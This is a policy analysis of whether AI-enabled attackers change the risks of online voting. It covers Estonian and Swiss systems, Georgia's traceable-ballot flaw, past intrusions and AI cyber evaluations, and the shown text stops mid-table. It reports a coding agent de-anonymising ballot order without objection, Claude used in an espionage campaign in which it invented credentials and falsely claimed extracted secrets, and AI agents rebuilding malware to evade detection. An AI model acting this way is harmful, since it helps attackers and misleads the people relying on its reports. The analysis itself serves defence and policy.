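# Whether AI-enabled attackers change the risk of online voting

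## How an online vote is cast, stored and counted

Online voting means returning a marked ballot over the internet, by web page, app or email. It is also called internet voting, or e-voting in Switzerland and Estonia. Researchers have documented serious flaws in many systems used in real elections. A skill barrier protected some of those elections, but it exists only because an attack needs scarce expertise or labour. AI makes both cheaper, so it matters which known flaws become easier to exploit and which election checks would still expose the fraud. Governments already face this question. On 27 November 2026 Estonia's Supreme Court struck down a plan to let citizens vote by phone in the parliamentary election of spring 2027. Its reasons included the risk of fake voting apps, which it saw rising with AI, according to Tähismaa's *Riigikohus tühistas otsuse mobiilhääletuse korraldamiseks*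 (2026). Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that five Swiss cantons took votes online two days later and that all five want to extend the service.

### What an election has to protect

An election, on paper or online, must protect five things. Eligibility means that only people on the voter roll vote, and that each of them has one vote counted. A correct count means that the published totals match the choices voters made. Secrecy means that nobody, including election officials, learns how a given person voted. Availability means that voters can cast their ballots in time and officials can count them. Freedom from coercion, which specialists call coercion resistance, goes further than secrecy. It means that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to, so that someone who pays or threatens them has no way to check their vote.

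These goals conflict. Publishing every voter's name next to their vote would remove any doubt about the count, but it would also end secrecy and freedom from coercion. A polling station avoids the conflict by physical means. A clerk checks the voter's name, a booth hides the choice, a box mixes the papers, and observers from rival parties watch the box. An online election has to reproduce each of these steps with software and cryptography, on machines whose workings observers cannot see.

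### The path of one vote

This section follows a vote through Estonia's system because the country has held binding online elections since 2005 and its election authorities describe the process in Valimised.ee's *Introduction to i-voting*. Switzerland handles some steps differently.

An online vote begins with the voter roll and a credential, which identifies the voter to the system. Estonians use a state ID card in a card reader, or the phone-based equivalents Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, with PIN codes. The credential contains a secret key for making digital signatures. Signing combines the key with a file to produce a long number. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed that file and that nobody has altered it since. The Swiss trials rely on paper sent by post. In Lucerne, according to Kanton Luzern's *E-Voting*, the voting card arrives six weeks before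 the vote, and a voter who loses it can no longer vote online.

Everyone has to trust the people who maintain the voter roll and those who make the credentials, and in Switzerland the printers and postal workers too. The roll may be wrong, or a thief or relative may use someone else's card or codes. The cards themselves may also have a hidden defect. A signatory of Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a January 2026 statement by 21 computer scientists, noted in reply to a reader's question that Estonia's system depends on the card issuers not having built in a back door. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that codes sent by post often reach Swiss citizens abroad far too late.

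Estonian officials publish a voting application on the election website immediately before voting opens, and the voter downloads it to a computer. The application checks eligibility, displays the right list of candidates and encrypts the choice. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes a linked private key, which the election authority guards. The application also mixes a new random number into each vote. Otherwise, because a ballot has so few possible answers, someone could encrypt every candidate's number and see which result matched the vote. The voter then signs the encrypted vote. The result is like a postal ballot in two envelopes, with the choice sealed in the inner one and the voter's name on the outer one.

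To vote online, the voter has to trust the computer, the application and whoever delivered the application. Malware on the device can encrypt a different choice from the one shown on the screen. Strong encryption doesn't prevent this, because the swap happens before the vote is encrypted. Voters can check for a swap with a second device in Estonia, or with return codes in Switzerland. Delivery was the main problem with Estonia's plan to let people vote on their phones. Google and Apple would have distributed the application through their stores, which, as Tähismaa explains, adapt the uploaded files to different types of device. Only the election auditor could have compared the adapted application with the source code, and only partially. The National Electoral Committee had itself argued in a 2025 case before Estonia's Supreme Court that a voter cannot independently verify an application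 from either store.

Voters have to trust the network less than any other stage, provided the vote is encrypted and signed before it is sent. An eavesdropper can't read the encrypted vote, and any change to it invalidates the signature. An attacker can still block or delay traffic, flood the servers until they stop responding, or lure voters to a fake site. A ballot attached to an ordinary email has none of this protection, so the operators of mail servers along the way may be able to read or change it.

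The vote then reaches a collecting server. In Estonia this server belongs to the Information System Authority (RIA), the state's cybersecurity agency, while the State Electoral Office organises the election and the National Electoral Committee certifies the result, according to RIA's *I-voting*. A separate registration service time-stamps each vote as it arrives, so auditors can later compare its records with the server's and notice any missing votes. An intruder or a dishonest administrator who controls the server could delete votes or shut voting down. They may also be able to replace ballots wholesale if votes don't carry the voter's own signature, which makes forgery harder.

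Estonia's server keeps online votes for up to a week with the voters' names attached, so that a later vote can replace an earlier one. Online voting runs from Monday at 9 a.m. to Saturday at 8 p.m., and during that time voters may vote again as often as they like. Only the last online vote counts, and a paper ballot overrides all online votes. Since 2021, this has included paper ballots cast on election Sunday. Estonia allows revoting to protect voters from coercion, because someone who watches a voter on Tuesday cannot know whether that person votes again on Friday. The protection works only if the voter can later vote unobserved.

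On Sunday evening, officials annul the replaced votes and remove the signatures from the rest. According to Valimised.ee, each vote then contains only an election identifier and a candidate's registration number, still encrypted. Secrecy now depends on these officials and on what happens to the signed originals. Anyone who kept a copy of the originals and later obtained the private key could see how each person voted.

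For that reason, no single official should hold the private key. Election authorities divide it among trustees, people or bodies who each hold a part. With threshold decryption, a set number of trustees, say two of three, must act together to decrypt the votes. If that number is low, a few colluding trustees can read votes early or with names attached, but if it is high, losing a few parts can make all the votes unreadable. Being unable to decrypt votes is a real risk. In March 2026, officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes, and the count went ahead without them.

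Adding up the opened votes is the easy part, but it still depends on software that people had to write and install. Anyone may attend the Estonian count, and officials explain each operation to the observers in Estonian and English before carrying it out, according to ERR's *Online voting*. An auditor repeats the work in another form, usually the next day. In this version, the encrypted votes go through a mixing step that should leave the totals unchanged. The auditor also checks that officials annulled the right votes. Some American counties add a stage in which staff print the ballots that arrived over the internet and feed them through a scanner, so the county's own computers must be trustworthy too.

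Forgery, theft and error also occur in paper elections, but the Princeton CITP statement warns that one attacker, anywhere in the world, could alter a very large number of online ballots in a single operation. People occasionally attempt large frauds with postal ballots, but according to the statement they are typically convicted.

### Why online banking is a poor comparison

People can move their savings by phone but not vote by phone, partly because banks don't have to prevent all fraud. They find much of it afterwards and repair the damage, which they can do because every payment has names on it. When a customer reports an unfamiliar item on a statement, the bank traces the money, then reverses the payment or covers the loss. It treats what it cannot recover as a cost of doing business.

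A secret ballot rules out the steps that banks and their customers use to detect and reverse fraud. Once officials have taken the names off, no record connects a person to a vote, so voters have no statement to check, and they would not notice a loss if their ballots were changed on the way. If investigators learned that 500 votes in the box were false, they could not identify and remove them, and in a close contest the only remedy would be to hold the election again. Banks can also tolerate a small, steady rate of fraud, but the same rate could change the result of an election decided by a few hundred votes.

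Estonia lets voters replace an online vote while it is still linked to their name, so someone who distrusts their computer can vote again from another one or on paper. This option ends before the count, and it helps only voters who already suspect a problem.

### Verifiability and software independence

With no way to look up a vote after the event, an online election needs some other evidence that its result is right. End-to-end verifiability is the property that voters and outsiders can check the whole route, and it has three parts:

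- Cast as intended: the encrypted vote that left the device contains the choice the voter made. Only the voter can check this, since nobody else knows the choice.
- Recorded as cast: the vote in the electronic ballot box is the one the device sent.
- Counted as recorded: the totals follow from the votes in the box, with none added, dropped or changed. Outsiders can check this without seeing any individual vote if the system publishes mathematical proofs, including one for the verifiable shuffle that re-encrypts and reorders the ballots.

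An election can pass all three tests and still go wrong. A ballot cast with a stolen credential passes them, as does one cast while someone watches and pressures the voter. A system can also prove that nobody changed the votes and still be offline on the last day of voting. Eligibility, coercion and availability therefore need separate safeguards.

Software independence is a broader standard that also applies to polling-station machines. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest, one of the 21 signatories, and John Wack of the US standards agency NIST proposed the idea in 2006. A scanner that reads hand-marked paper ballots can meet the standard even if its code is bad, because people can count the ballots by hand. The definition covers malicious changes as well as honest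 mistakes, so whether a system meets it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. This makes the standard useful when attacks are getting easier.

Rivest and Wack also described a stronger form of software independence, in which officials who find an error can work out the correct result without rerunning the election. Well-kept paper ballots make this possible. An online system has no paper made by the voter to go back to, so it can be software-independent only through end-to-end checks. The value of those checks depends on how many voters carry them out and what officials can do when someone reports a mismatch. The Princeton CITP signatories think such systems fail here, because a voter who catches the software tampering with their vote cannot prove it to anyone else.

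### What countries use today

Online voting systems in use differ most in how much evidence they leave for checking votes. The weakest let voters return ballots by email or through a web portal with no independent check. The voter sends a marked ballot as a file, and an official prints it or copies it onto paper for counting. If the file was changed on the voter's device or on a server, the official has nothing to compare it with. An official who opens an attachment bearing the voter's name can also see how that person voted.

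Federal law requires states to offer blank ballots electronically to military and overseas voters, but lets each state decide how those voters may return their marked ballots. About thirty states accept some of these ballots by email, web portal or fax, and a smaller group also gives voters with disabilities this option. Several states ask voters who use it to waive their right to a secret ballot. The United States could not simply copy Estonia's online voting system, which relies on a universal smart ID card that Americans don't have.

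Other places use an app or website that encrypts votes but requires the public to trust the vendor to store and count them correctly. West Virginia let some overseas voters use a phone app from the company Voatz in 2018. The largest current example is probably Ontario, where about half of the municipalities offered online voting in their 2022 elections. These municipalities buy the service from private companies, and most residents who use it cannot independently confirm what the server recorded.

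Estonia and Switzerland run online voting systems built for verification. In Estonia, the share of votes cast online rose from 1.9% in 2005 to 46.7% in the 2019 European Parliament election, according to Youth Wiki's *E-participation*. In the 2023 parliamentary election, 312,181 people voted online, 51.2% of all who took part, according to InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026). With a share that large, a fault affecting every online vote could decide who governs. The November ruling leaves voting by computer in place for 2027.

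Switzerland has moved much more slowly. Fifteen cantons have held more than 300 trials since 2004, as Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting* records. The trials stopped in 2019, after researchers found a serious flaw in a new system from Swiss Post, the national postal company, and resumed in 2023 with a redesigned one. Federal rules limit them to 10% of the national electorate and 30% of a canton's, although Swissinfo notes that citizens abroad and people with disabilities do not count towards the limits. Inside IT gives these figures for the vote of 29 November 2026:

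| Canton | Who could vote online | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Graubünden | 10,595 registered voters | 18.4% of votes came in online |
| Lucerne | About 7,070 citizens abroad | About 1,850 voters |
| Neuchâtel | 19,115 registered voters | 9,755 voters |
| St Gallen | Citizens abroad and voters in 66 of 75 communes | 16,740 votes on the federal questions |
| Thurgau | Nearly a third of about 183,900 voters | No figure |

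Lucerne, Neuchâtel and St Gallen together took about 28,000 online votes, less than a tenth of Estonia's 2023 total. Graubünden will extend online voting to 20 more communes in February 2027, which will give about 66% of its voters access, and Lucerne will open it to residents of six communes from 2028. Basel-Stadt has suspended its trials until the end of 2026.

France falls between Ontario and these two. Its citizens abroad can elect their members of parliament online, and they cast several hundred thousand votes that way in 2024. The French system gives voters a receipt that lets them check that their vote is in the ballot box, but they must still place a good deal of trust in the operator and their own computers.

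## How AI changes what an attack costs

The danger from a flaw in a voting system depends on how many people can exploit it, how many of them try and how often they get away with it. AI affects these three things unequally, and a rough model keeps them apart:

Expected undetected successes = capable attackers × share who try × chance of undetected success

Capable attackers are people or groups with enough skill and labour to attack a given election. An undetected success is an attack that changes or exposes votes without any check bringing it to light. Nobody has reliable figures for these factors, so all the numbers in this table are invented:

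| Invented case | Capable attackers | Share who try | Chance of undetected success | Expected undetected successes per election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks, before AI | 5 | 2% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Weak checks, with AI | 500 | 2% | 50% | 5 |
| Strong checks, before AI | 5 | 2% | 1% | 0.001 |
| Strong checks, with AI | 500 | 2% | 1% | 0.1 |

With weak checks, undetected successes rise from one every twenty elections to five per election. With strong checks, they rise from one every thousand elections to one every ten. Both rates rise a hundredfold, but the rate with strong checks stays fifty times lower. To return to one every twenty elections, an authority with weak checks would have to cut the chance of undetected success from 50% to 0.5%.

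The election in the first row looks fairly safe only because the skill barrier limits the number of people able to attack it to five. If more people gain the skill, it can become unsafe without any change to the voting system. The number of attackers matters even with strong checks. If ten people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds unnoticed is 99.9% with weak checks and 9.6% with strong ones.

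Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It holds the share who try at 2%, but if the original five are intelligence services, the 495 newcomers may have much less reason to attack an election. But a cheap attack may also tempt people who would never have paid for an expensive one. Newcomers may be clumsier and easier to catch. Attempts are rarely independent, since many attackers may rely on the same flaw and one patch would stop them all. The model also leaves out detected attacks, which can still force officials to rerun an election.

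### What gets cheaper and what doesn't

AI mainly raises the number of capable attackers by supplying skill and labour. It can read a technical paper, write software based on it, run the software, and fix the errors. It also lets one attacker target more elections. In the model, a group that can attack ten elections as easily as one counts ten times.

Physical access and an insider's position are harder for AI to replace. Someone who wants to open a ballot box or tamper with a machine in a locked warehouse still has to get there. After the 2020 election, local officials in Georgia let computer technicians hired by allies of Donald Trump copy the state's election software, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution recounted in August 2026. Those technicians needed an official's permission far more than they needed expertise. AI cannot give an outsider an official's authority, though it can help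 the outsider trick an official into giving up a password.

AI also has little effect on evidence outside the attacker's reach. Better software can't alter a marked paper ballot in a sealed box, so the third factor depends much more on how an election authority designs its election than on who attacks it.

### The Georgia ballots

The best-documented test of the skill barrier comes from Georgia and involves a flaw in scanners for paper ballots, not online voting. The flaw affects the secrecy of votes but does not let anyone change them.

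In-person voters in Georgia make their choices on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot that they feed into a scanner. For each ballot, the scanner stores an image and a cast-vote record, which lists the voter's choices but not their name. Georgia makes these records public so that outsiders can examine the results. To hide the order in which people voted, the scanner labels each record with a number that is supposed to be random.

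In 2022 researchers at the University of Michigan and Auburn University found that ballot scanners made by Dominion Voting Systems, since renamed Liberty Vote, gave ballot records predictable numbers. *DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes how anyone could use these numbers to put the ballots back in the order in which they were cast. Someone who also knew when particular people had voted could then link names to ballots. Parts of 21 US states and parts of Canada used the scanners. The researchers told Dominion in August 2022 and published a warning in October. A corrected version of the software received federal certification on 16 March 2023.

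Georgia did not install it. State officials mostly dismissed the weakness as too convoluted for people to exploit, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In 2026, Max Springer, a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton who studies AI, tested this skill barrier argument.

In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, Springer says he is not a security researcher and has never been to Georgia. He paid $20 for access to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs until it reaches a goal. He gave it the published research, asked whether the flaw was usable in Georgia, and supplied public records from the state's May 2026 primary. Within a few hours he had recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots, or 98.9% of the in-person ballots in 114 of the 139 counties he examined. The agent never refused or raised a concern. Springer did not touch a voting machine or enter a network.

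How much of this was due to AI is debatable. Springer estimates that a trained programmer would once have needed weeks or months to turn such a paper into working software. But Crimmins and colleagues had broken the protection with pen and paper, and thought that even unsophisticated attackers could exploit its weakness. The barrier to an attack was therefore already low, and the agent probably contributed more labour than insight. It discovered nothing new, since the researchers had already done the hard part and published it. Springer has a doctorate in applied mathematics, so he is an imperfect stand-in for the general public.

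Jeanne Dufort, who chairs a county Democratic committee in Georgia, says she used AI to match voters in one rural county to their primary ballots in a few hours, without technical training. Her statement appears in Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026). She is a plaintiff in that lawsuit, so her account carries less weight than an independent replication would.

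Crimmins and colleagues point out that election officials cannot detect anyone exploiting the flaw, because the attacker only reads records that are already public. In the model, an attacker who keeps quiet has a close to 100% chance of going undetected. That left little except lack of skill and fear of the law to protect voters. Sara Tindall Ghazal, a member of the State Election Board, noted that revealing how someone voted is a felony (Brumback, 2026, *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*). That penalty may reduce the share of people who try, but it works poorly against someone who never reveals what they have learned.

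### Can anyone confirm the matches?

The evidence that voters can be identified is weaker than the evidence that the order of their ballots can be recovered. Springer distinguishes two levels of certainty. From the first set of public files alone, he could match about 1% of early in-person voters, because each was the only person who could have cast a particular ballot. Additional public records let him match more voters in two places. In Heard County, which had 650 early in-person voters, he reports that the agent tied most of them to a specific ballot and placed the rest to within a single swap. He reports the same result for 1,860 early voters at Ball Ground, a busy voting centre in Cherokee County. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution put the total matched "with fair certainty" at more than 2,200 people.

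One reader replied that Springer had no way of knowing whether these matches were right. People take different amounts of time to vote, so they may not scan their ballots in the order they signed in. If one person signs in and leaves without voting, every later match may be off by one. Nobody can test the matches without exposing real voters, and an exposed voter could deny that the ballot was theirs. Gabriel Sterling of the Georgia secretary of state's office similarly said that pairing a voter with a ballot still involved a fair amount of guessing.

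This is a good objection to the claim that Springer identified every voter at those two sites. It doesn't affect the recovered order of the 1.52 million ballots, which follows from the numbers on the records. It also does little to weaken the claim for the 1% of voters who were alone in their category. Some of them might be identifiable even if the records were perfectly shuffled, since Crimmins and colleagues note that a few voters cast ballots with a combination of contests that hardly anyone else has.

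A probable match can still do harm. An employer who wants to punish staff for their votes may not insist on proof, and a wrong match would hurt someone who had voted the other way. A probable match is less useful for vote buying, because a buyer who pays for results needs to know that the seller voted as agreed.

Sterling doubted that anyone would bother. He told the Associated Press that mail ballots offered an easier route to vote buying or coercion, and that campaigns could more cheaply reach voters who fit a certain profile. His argument is about what share of potential attackers would try, and it has some support. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw maliciously, although quiet use would leave no such evidence.

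The state responded mainly by restricting the records. The secretary of state's office told counties to pass on certain records requests, said it would black out the problematic information, and began working with a vendor to scramble the order before release. Sterling expected the new instructions to make matching impossible. Marilyn Marks, who runs the Coalition for Good Governance, replied that insiders and vendors would still hold the traceable files, and that the only acceptable remedy was to stop recording the information. On 13 November 2026 she and two other plaintiffs asked a court to stop VotingWorks, which helps Georgia with its post-election audit, from accepting such files. According to the coalition, VotingWorks says it removes a ballot identifier before the files reach its server, but the plaintiffs argue that the records often remain traceable without it.

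Secrecy and openness conflict here as they do in online voting. Ballot-by-ballot records let outsiders repeat the count, and withholding them to protect voters weakens that check. But the loss is smaller than it looks. Crimmins and colleagues argue that digital records have limited value against electronic tampering, because an attacker who changes the count could change the records too. An audit of the original paper ballots would catch the tampering.

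### Evidence from real intrusions

Springer's agent worked on public files, but attacking an online election usually means breaking into a defended computer, so evidence about intrusion is more relevant to online voting.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

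The campaign shows that AI can save attackers a lot of labour, but it is weaker evidence that AI reduces the skill they need. The human operators chose the targets and built the framework that directed the AI, and they probably belonged to a group that could have carried out intrusions anyway. Most attempts failed, and Claude made mistakes that a competent human hacker would be unlikely to make, sometimes inventing login details or claiming to have extracted secrets that were already public.

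Ten months later Anthropic had evidence of weaker groups doing similar things. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Lone criminals, a politically motivated hacker and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against several victims. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. One breach of a software company went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. None of the intrusions involved Anthropic's most capable models.

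The espionage case is also relevant to the third factor. A Russian-linked group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. AI can therefore help an intruder stay hidden in a network, which weakens any election system that relies only on detecting intruders. But AI does not help the intruder alter a paper ballot or a record that someone else holds.

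Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. It can see only what people do with its own models, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI tools to defenders. Its analysis of a broader sample, 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, points in the same direction. Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now differed from low-risk ones in their ability to organise AI systems into a working operation, known as orchestration, rather than in technical skill. Orchestration also takes skill, so an AI subscription alone doesn't make someone a capable attacker, but software that anyone can download now supplies part of that skill, and the number of capable attackers has grown.

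### What independent tests measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under controlled conditions, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its ability to find software flaws.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of isolated, expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a longer exercise called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker takes over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The model was the first to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

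Within weeks AISI had stronger results. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the takeover in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The later Mythos version also solved a second network, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* places these results in a longer trend, based on how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two new models then exceeded that faster trend too.

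These results are hard to apply to an election server. In the simulated networks, the attacker already had a foothold, nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The trend measurements, on the other hand, understate what the models can do. AISI capped the amount of text each model could process per task so that it could compare models over time, and it found that performance kept improving with a larger allowance. The trend measurements also included only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

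A cautious reading of these tests is that AI can now take over small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. Some election offices and small vendors may run such networks. A national authority whose staff watch its servers around the clock is a harder target, but the tests do not measure how much harder.

### What defenders gain

The AI abilities that help an attacker find a flaw also help the software's owner find it first. Defenders have the advantage of full access to the source code, and they can start months before the election. Fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker, which in the model reduces the number of people capable of attacking. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

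Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure so that they could repair their systems before similar tools became widely available. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Election vendors could use the same tools alongside existing methods such as Switzerland's public intrusion tests, in which anyone may lawfully attack a copy of the system.

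The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, makes the fullest case for calm in *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026). It argues that AI intensifies existing threats to elections rather than creating new kinds, and that officials have been preparing for them since Russia targeted voter databases in 2016. Most states now require a second proof of identity for access to those databases, monitor their networks and keep regular backups. The federal government spent over $1 billion to update election technology between 2018 and 2024. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), a guide for election staff, also describes AI as magnifying existing threats, at least for the 2026 midterms.

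A hundredfold increase in attackers is also a difference of degree, so the argument depends on what happens to the third factor. The Brennan Center has a good answer for most American voters. Nearly every vote now leaves a paper record that people can review by hand, whereas in 2016 a quarter of votes went through paperless systems. Officials also keep printed ballots and paper voter lists in case the technology fails. These measures work even if an attacker gets in.

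Better passwords and monitoring help online voting systems as much as any others, but the reassurance about paper does not carry over to them.

Finding flaws with AI is also of little use to an election office that cannot afford to fix them. The Brennan Center reports that the federal government has withdrawn much of its support for election security. In the center's 2026 survey, 75% of local officials said their state or local government had not made up for the cuts.

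### Why patches arrive late

Unlike most organisations, election offices often can't install an urgent security update within days and put up with some disruption, as the long delay in Georgia illustrates.

Certification is the first obstacle to correcting a flaw. Many states accept only voting equipment that a laboratory has tested and the federal Election Assistance Commission has approved. Dominion submitted its correction on 4 October 2022, only six weeks after the researchers reported the flaw. The commission has a faster review for minor changes, but Dominion bundled the correction into a major update, which needed a full review. The commission approved the update 206 days after the first report. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 2.7-fold in that time.

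After federal approval, Georgia's secretary of state also had to certify the update. Voting equipment usually stays off the internet, so a technician must install the update on each device in person. Georgia has tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners. Officials estimated the cost at $15 million. The legislature did not provide the money, and the secretary of state's office did not request it in 2026.

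Officials also cannot move an election to allow more time for an update, and a rushed update could be faulty and stop people from voting. When the State Election Board considered requiring an update in August 2026, the secretary of state's lawyer, Charlene McGowan, replied that staff were already building the November ballots and would finish before the rule could take effect. The board rejected the proposal, partly because some members doubted they had the authority to order the update.

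On 1 October, a month before the election, the board changed course and required the secretary of state, in a split vote, to install the update, which records of the vote describe as free (WSB-TV, *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines*, 2026). Technicians would still have to install it, and in mid-November the Coalition for Good Governance was still accusing the secretary of state of refusing to update the software. Two Republicans on the board also criticised the plan from the two Republican Party bodies to have poll workers collect and shuffle the paper ballots by hand, and the board did not take it up at once (Thanawala, *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan*, 2026).

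Officials may also not find out that they have a problem. The Election Assistance Commission had no complete list of who used the affected scanners. The researchers warned California's chief of elections in October 2022 and named San Francisco, but the state did not tell the city. San Francisco began publishing traceable records on election day, and when it tried to remove the revealing numbers in March 2024, it missed some. A patch cannot undo such releases, because anyone may have kept a copy.

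These delays were easier to tolerate when an attacker also needed months. Researchers who find a flaw usually warn the vendor, allow time for a repair and then publish, so users learn of the danger and other experts can check the work. If an agent can turn the published details into a working attack within hours, everyone who hasn't installed the repair by then is exposed. Springer concludes that officials must patch much faster and researchers must reconsider how they disclose flaws. Keeping the details secret longer would help only if nobody else, with or without AI, found the same flaw in the meantime.

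Crimmins and colleagues propose that vendors issue small security patches separately from major updates, that states budget for an update every year, and that the federal commission withdraw certification from versions that lack important fixes. Annual updates would also keep staff in practice for an emergency.

Online voting has an advantage here, because its operators can update a few central servers instead of thousands of scanners. But the corrected voting application still has to reach every voter, and outside experts have little time to examine a correction made days before the vote. If someone discovers the flaw after voting has begun, officials must also decide what to do with the votes already cast. The only quick remedy that needs no new software is to close online voting and send voters to polling stations. That works only if officials have kept enough polling stations, staff and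 printed ballots for everyone who would otherwise have voted online.

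## Intrusion into election servers

Administrators can patch central servers quickly, but a single intruder on those servers could reach all the online votes in an election. The intruder's options depend mainly on whether the votes arrive readable, or encrypted and signed by the voter.

| Deployment | Changing votes | Reading votes | Stopping the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email or web portal without checks | Easy, and officials have nothing to compare the votes with | Easy, often with names attached | Possible |
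| App or website whose operator the public must trust | Possible for an intruder who controls the software that stores or counts votes | Possible if the server sees votes before encryption, or if the intruder gets the key | Possible |
| Estonia | Forgery needs the voters' signing keys; deletions should show up in the separate registration records | Needs the private key | Possible |
| Switzerland | Return codes and the officials' verification software should expose changes | Needs the private key | Possible |

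Even the best of these designs cannot stop an intruder from shutting the election down. The Swiss Federal Chancellery, or Bundeskanzlei (2026), reaches a similar view in its latest risk assessment, in which officials estimated likelihoods by judgement rather than measurement. Allowing for existing safeguards, the officials gave a politically motivated attacker with large resources a low likelihood of changing votes, a medium likelihood of breaking ballot secrecy and a high likelihood of keeping people from voting.

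### The Washington, D.C. trial

The elections board of Washington, D.C. planned to let overseas voters return ballots through a website in the November 2010 election. It first held a mock election and invited anyone to attack the site. A team of four from the University of Michigan accepted, and described its attack in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012).

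Voters uploaded marked ballots to the server, which encrypted them, and officials kept the decryption key offline. But encrypting the ballots on the server gave little protection against someone who controlled it.

The team read the published source code and within a few hours found a mistake in one line of the code that handled uploaded ballots. Within 48 hours of the launch they had almost complete control of the election server. They replaced every ballot already cast with one of their own and made the server replace later ones too. They could also read nearly every vote, because the software had left unencrypted copies behind. The server's records linked those copies to voters.

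They also found a 937-page file that someone had uploaded as a test. It contained the letters to the city's real overseas voters, including their login codes for the real election. That election was due to open online within days, which left too little time to mail new codes. Any intruder who found the file could have voted in those people's names.

The team had left a deliberate clue by making the page that thanked people for voting play the University of Michigan's fight song, but officials noticed nothing for nearly two business days. They learned of the intrusion when someone on a mailing list asked what the tune was. Without the music, the intruders might have stayed much longer. The intrusion detection system had missed the attack because nobody had configured it to read encrypted traffic. To find the altered code, officials had to compare the server with an earlier copy, which took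 several days.

The team separately got into the network equipment through a device that still had its factory password. There they saw other attackers, from Iran, China, India and New Jersey, trying to guess passwords. Wolchok and colleagues believed these attempts were routine internet activity unrelated to the election. Some kinds of attack were therefore already automated and took little effort in 2010, but finding the mistake in the ballot software still required people who knew what to look for.

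The board dropped its plan to accept ballots online. Overseas voters could still download a blank ballot, but they had to print it and post it back.

AI would probably make this attack much easier today. The source code was public and the error was small, and the AISI results suggest that current models can do much of this work without an expert. But the board's own staff could also have run such a model before the launch, and the error needed only a tiny fix. AI would have helped less with recovery. As Wolchok and colleagues note, the system had no independent way to audit the ballots, so officials who distrusted the software had nothing else to count. Frequent backups would have helped, but a stolen backup could reveal how people had voted.

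### iVote in New South Wales

Two researchers found a serious flaw in iVote, the online voting system that New South Wales, Australia, used for its state election in March 2015. They found it while people were casting real votes, whereas the Washington attack took place during a test. Princeton CITP's *Security flaw in New South Wales* reports that up to a quarter of a million people were expected to use iVote, which its creators, the state's electoral commission and the vendor Scytl, described as private, secure and verifiable.

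The weakness was in a component from outside the voting system, and it exposed the live connections between voters' browsers and the voting site. Teague and Halderman (2015), in *Comment*, warned that someone could have read or changed votes without the voters knowing. They estimated that about 66,000 votes were at risk, all cast between Monday 16 March and midday on Saturday 21 March. That was roughly a quarter of the expected online vote, and a week of voting remained.

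An inspection of only the commission's and Scytl's own code could have missed this flaw, because an online election also depends on every outside service that its pages use. One weak service can make the election insecure even if the rest of the system was built carefully. The Washington board could cancel its plan with little disruption, but when this flaw was found, the commission in New South Wales already held tens of thousands of votes that nobody could fully verify.

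New South Wales kept using iVote. In 2019 Vanessa Teague, one of the two researchers, confirmed that the version used in that year's election had a different flaw, which might have allowed false proofs that ballots had been decrypted correctly (Computerworld, *Flaw in NSW's iVote platform confirmed by researcher*, 2019). The state's Supreme Court voided three council results after an iVote outage in 2021 (Princeton CITP).

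### Six public tests in Switzerland

Swiss Post has held six public intrusion tests of its voting system, and together they are the best available record of how one online voting system stands up to outsiders over time. Federal law requires the tests. Five of them compare as follows:

| Test | Activity | Reports | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2019 | About 3,200 participants | 173 | 16, all at the lowest level |
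| August–September 2022 | About 3,400 participants | 2 | 1 low |
| June–July 2024 | 6,923 IP addresses | 4 | 1 low |
| July–August 2025 | 2,600 IP addresses | Not stated | 1 low |
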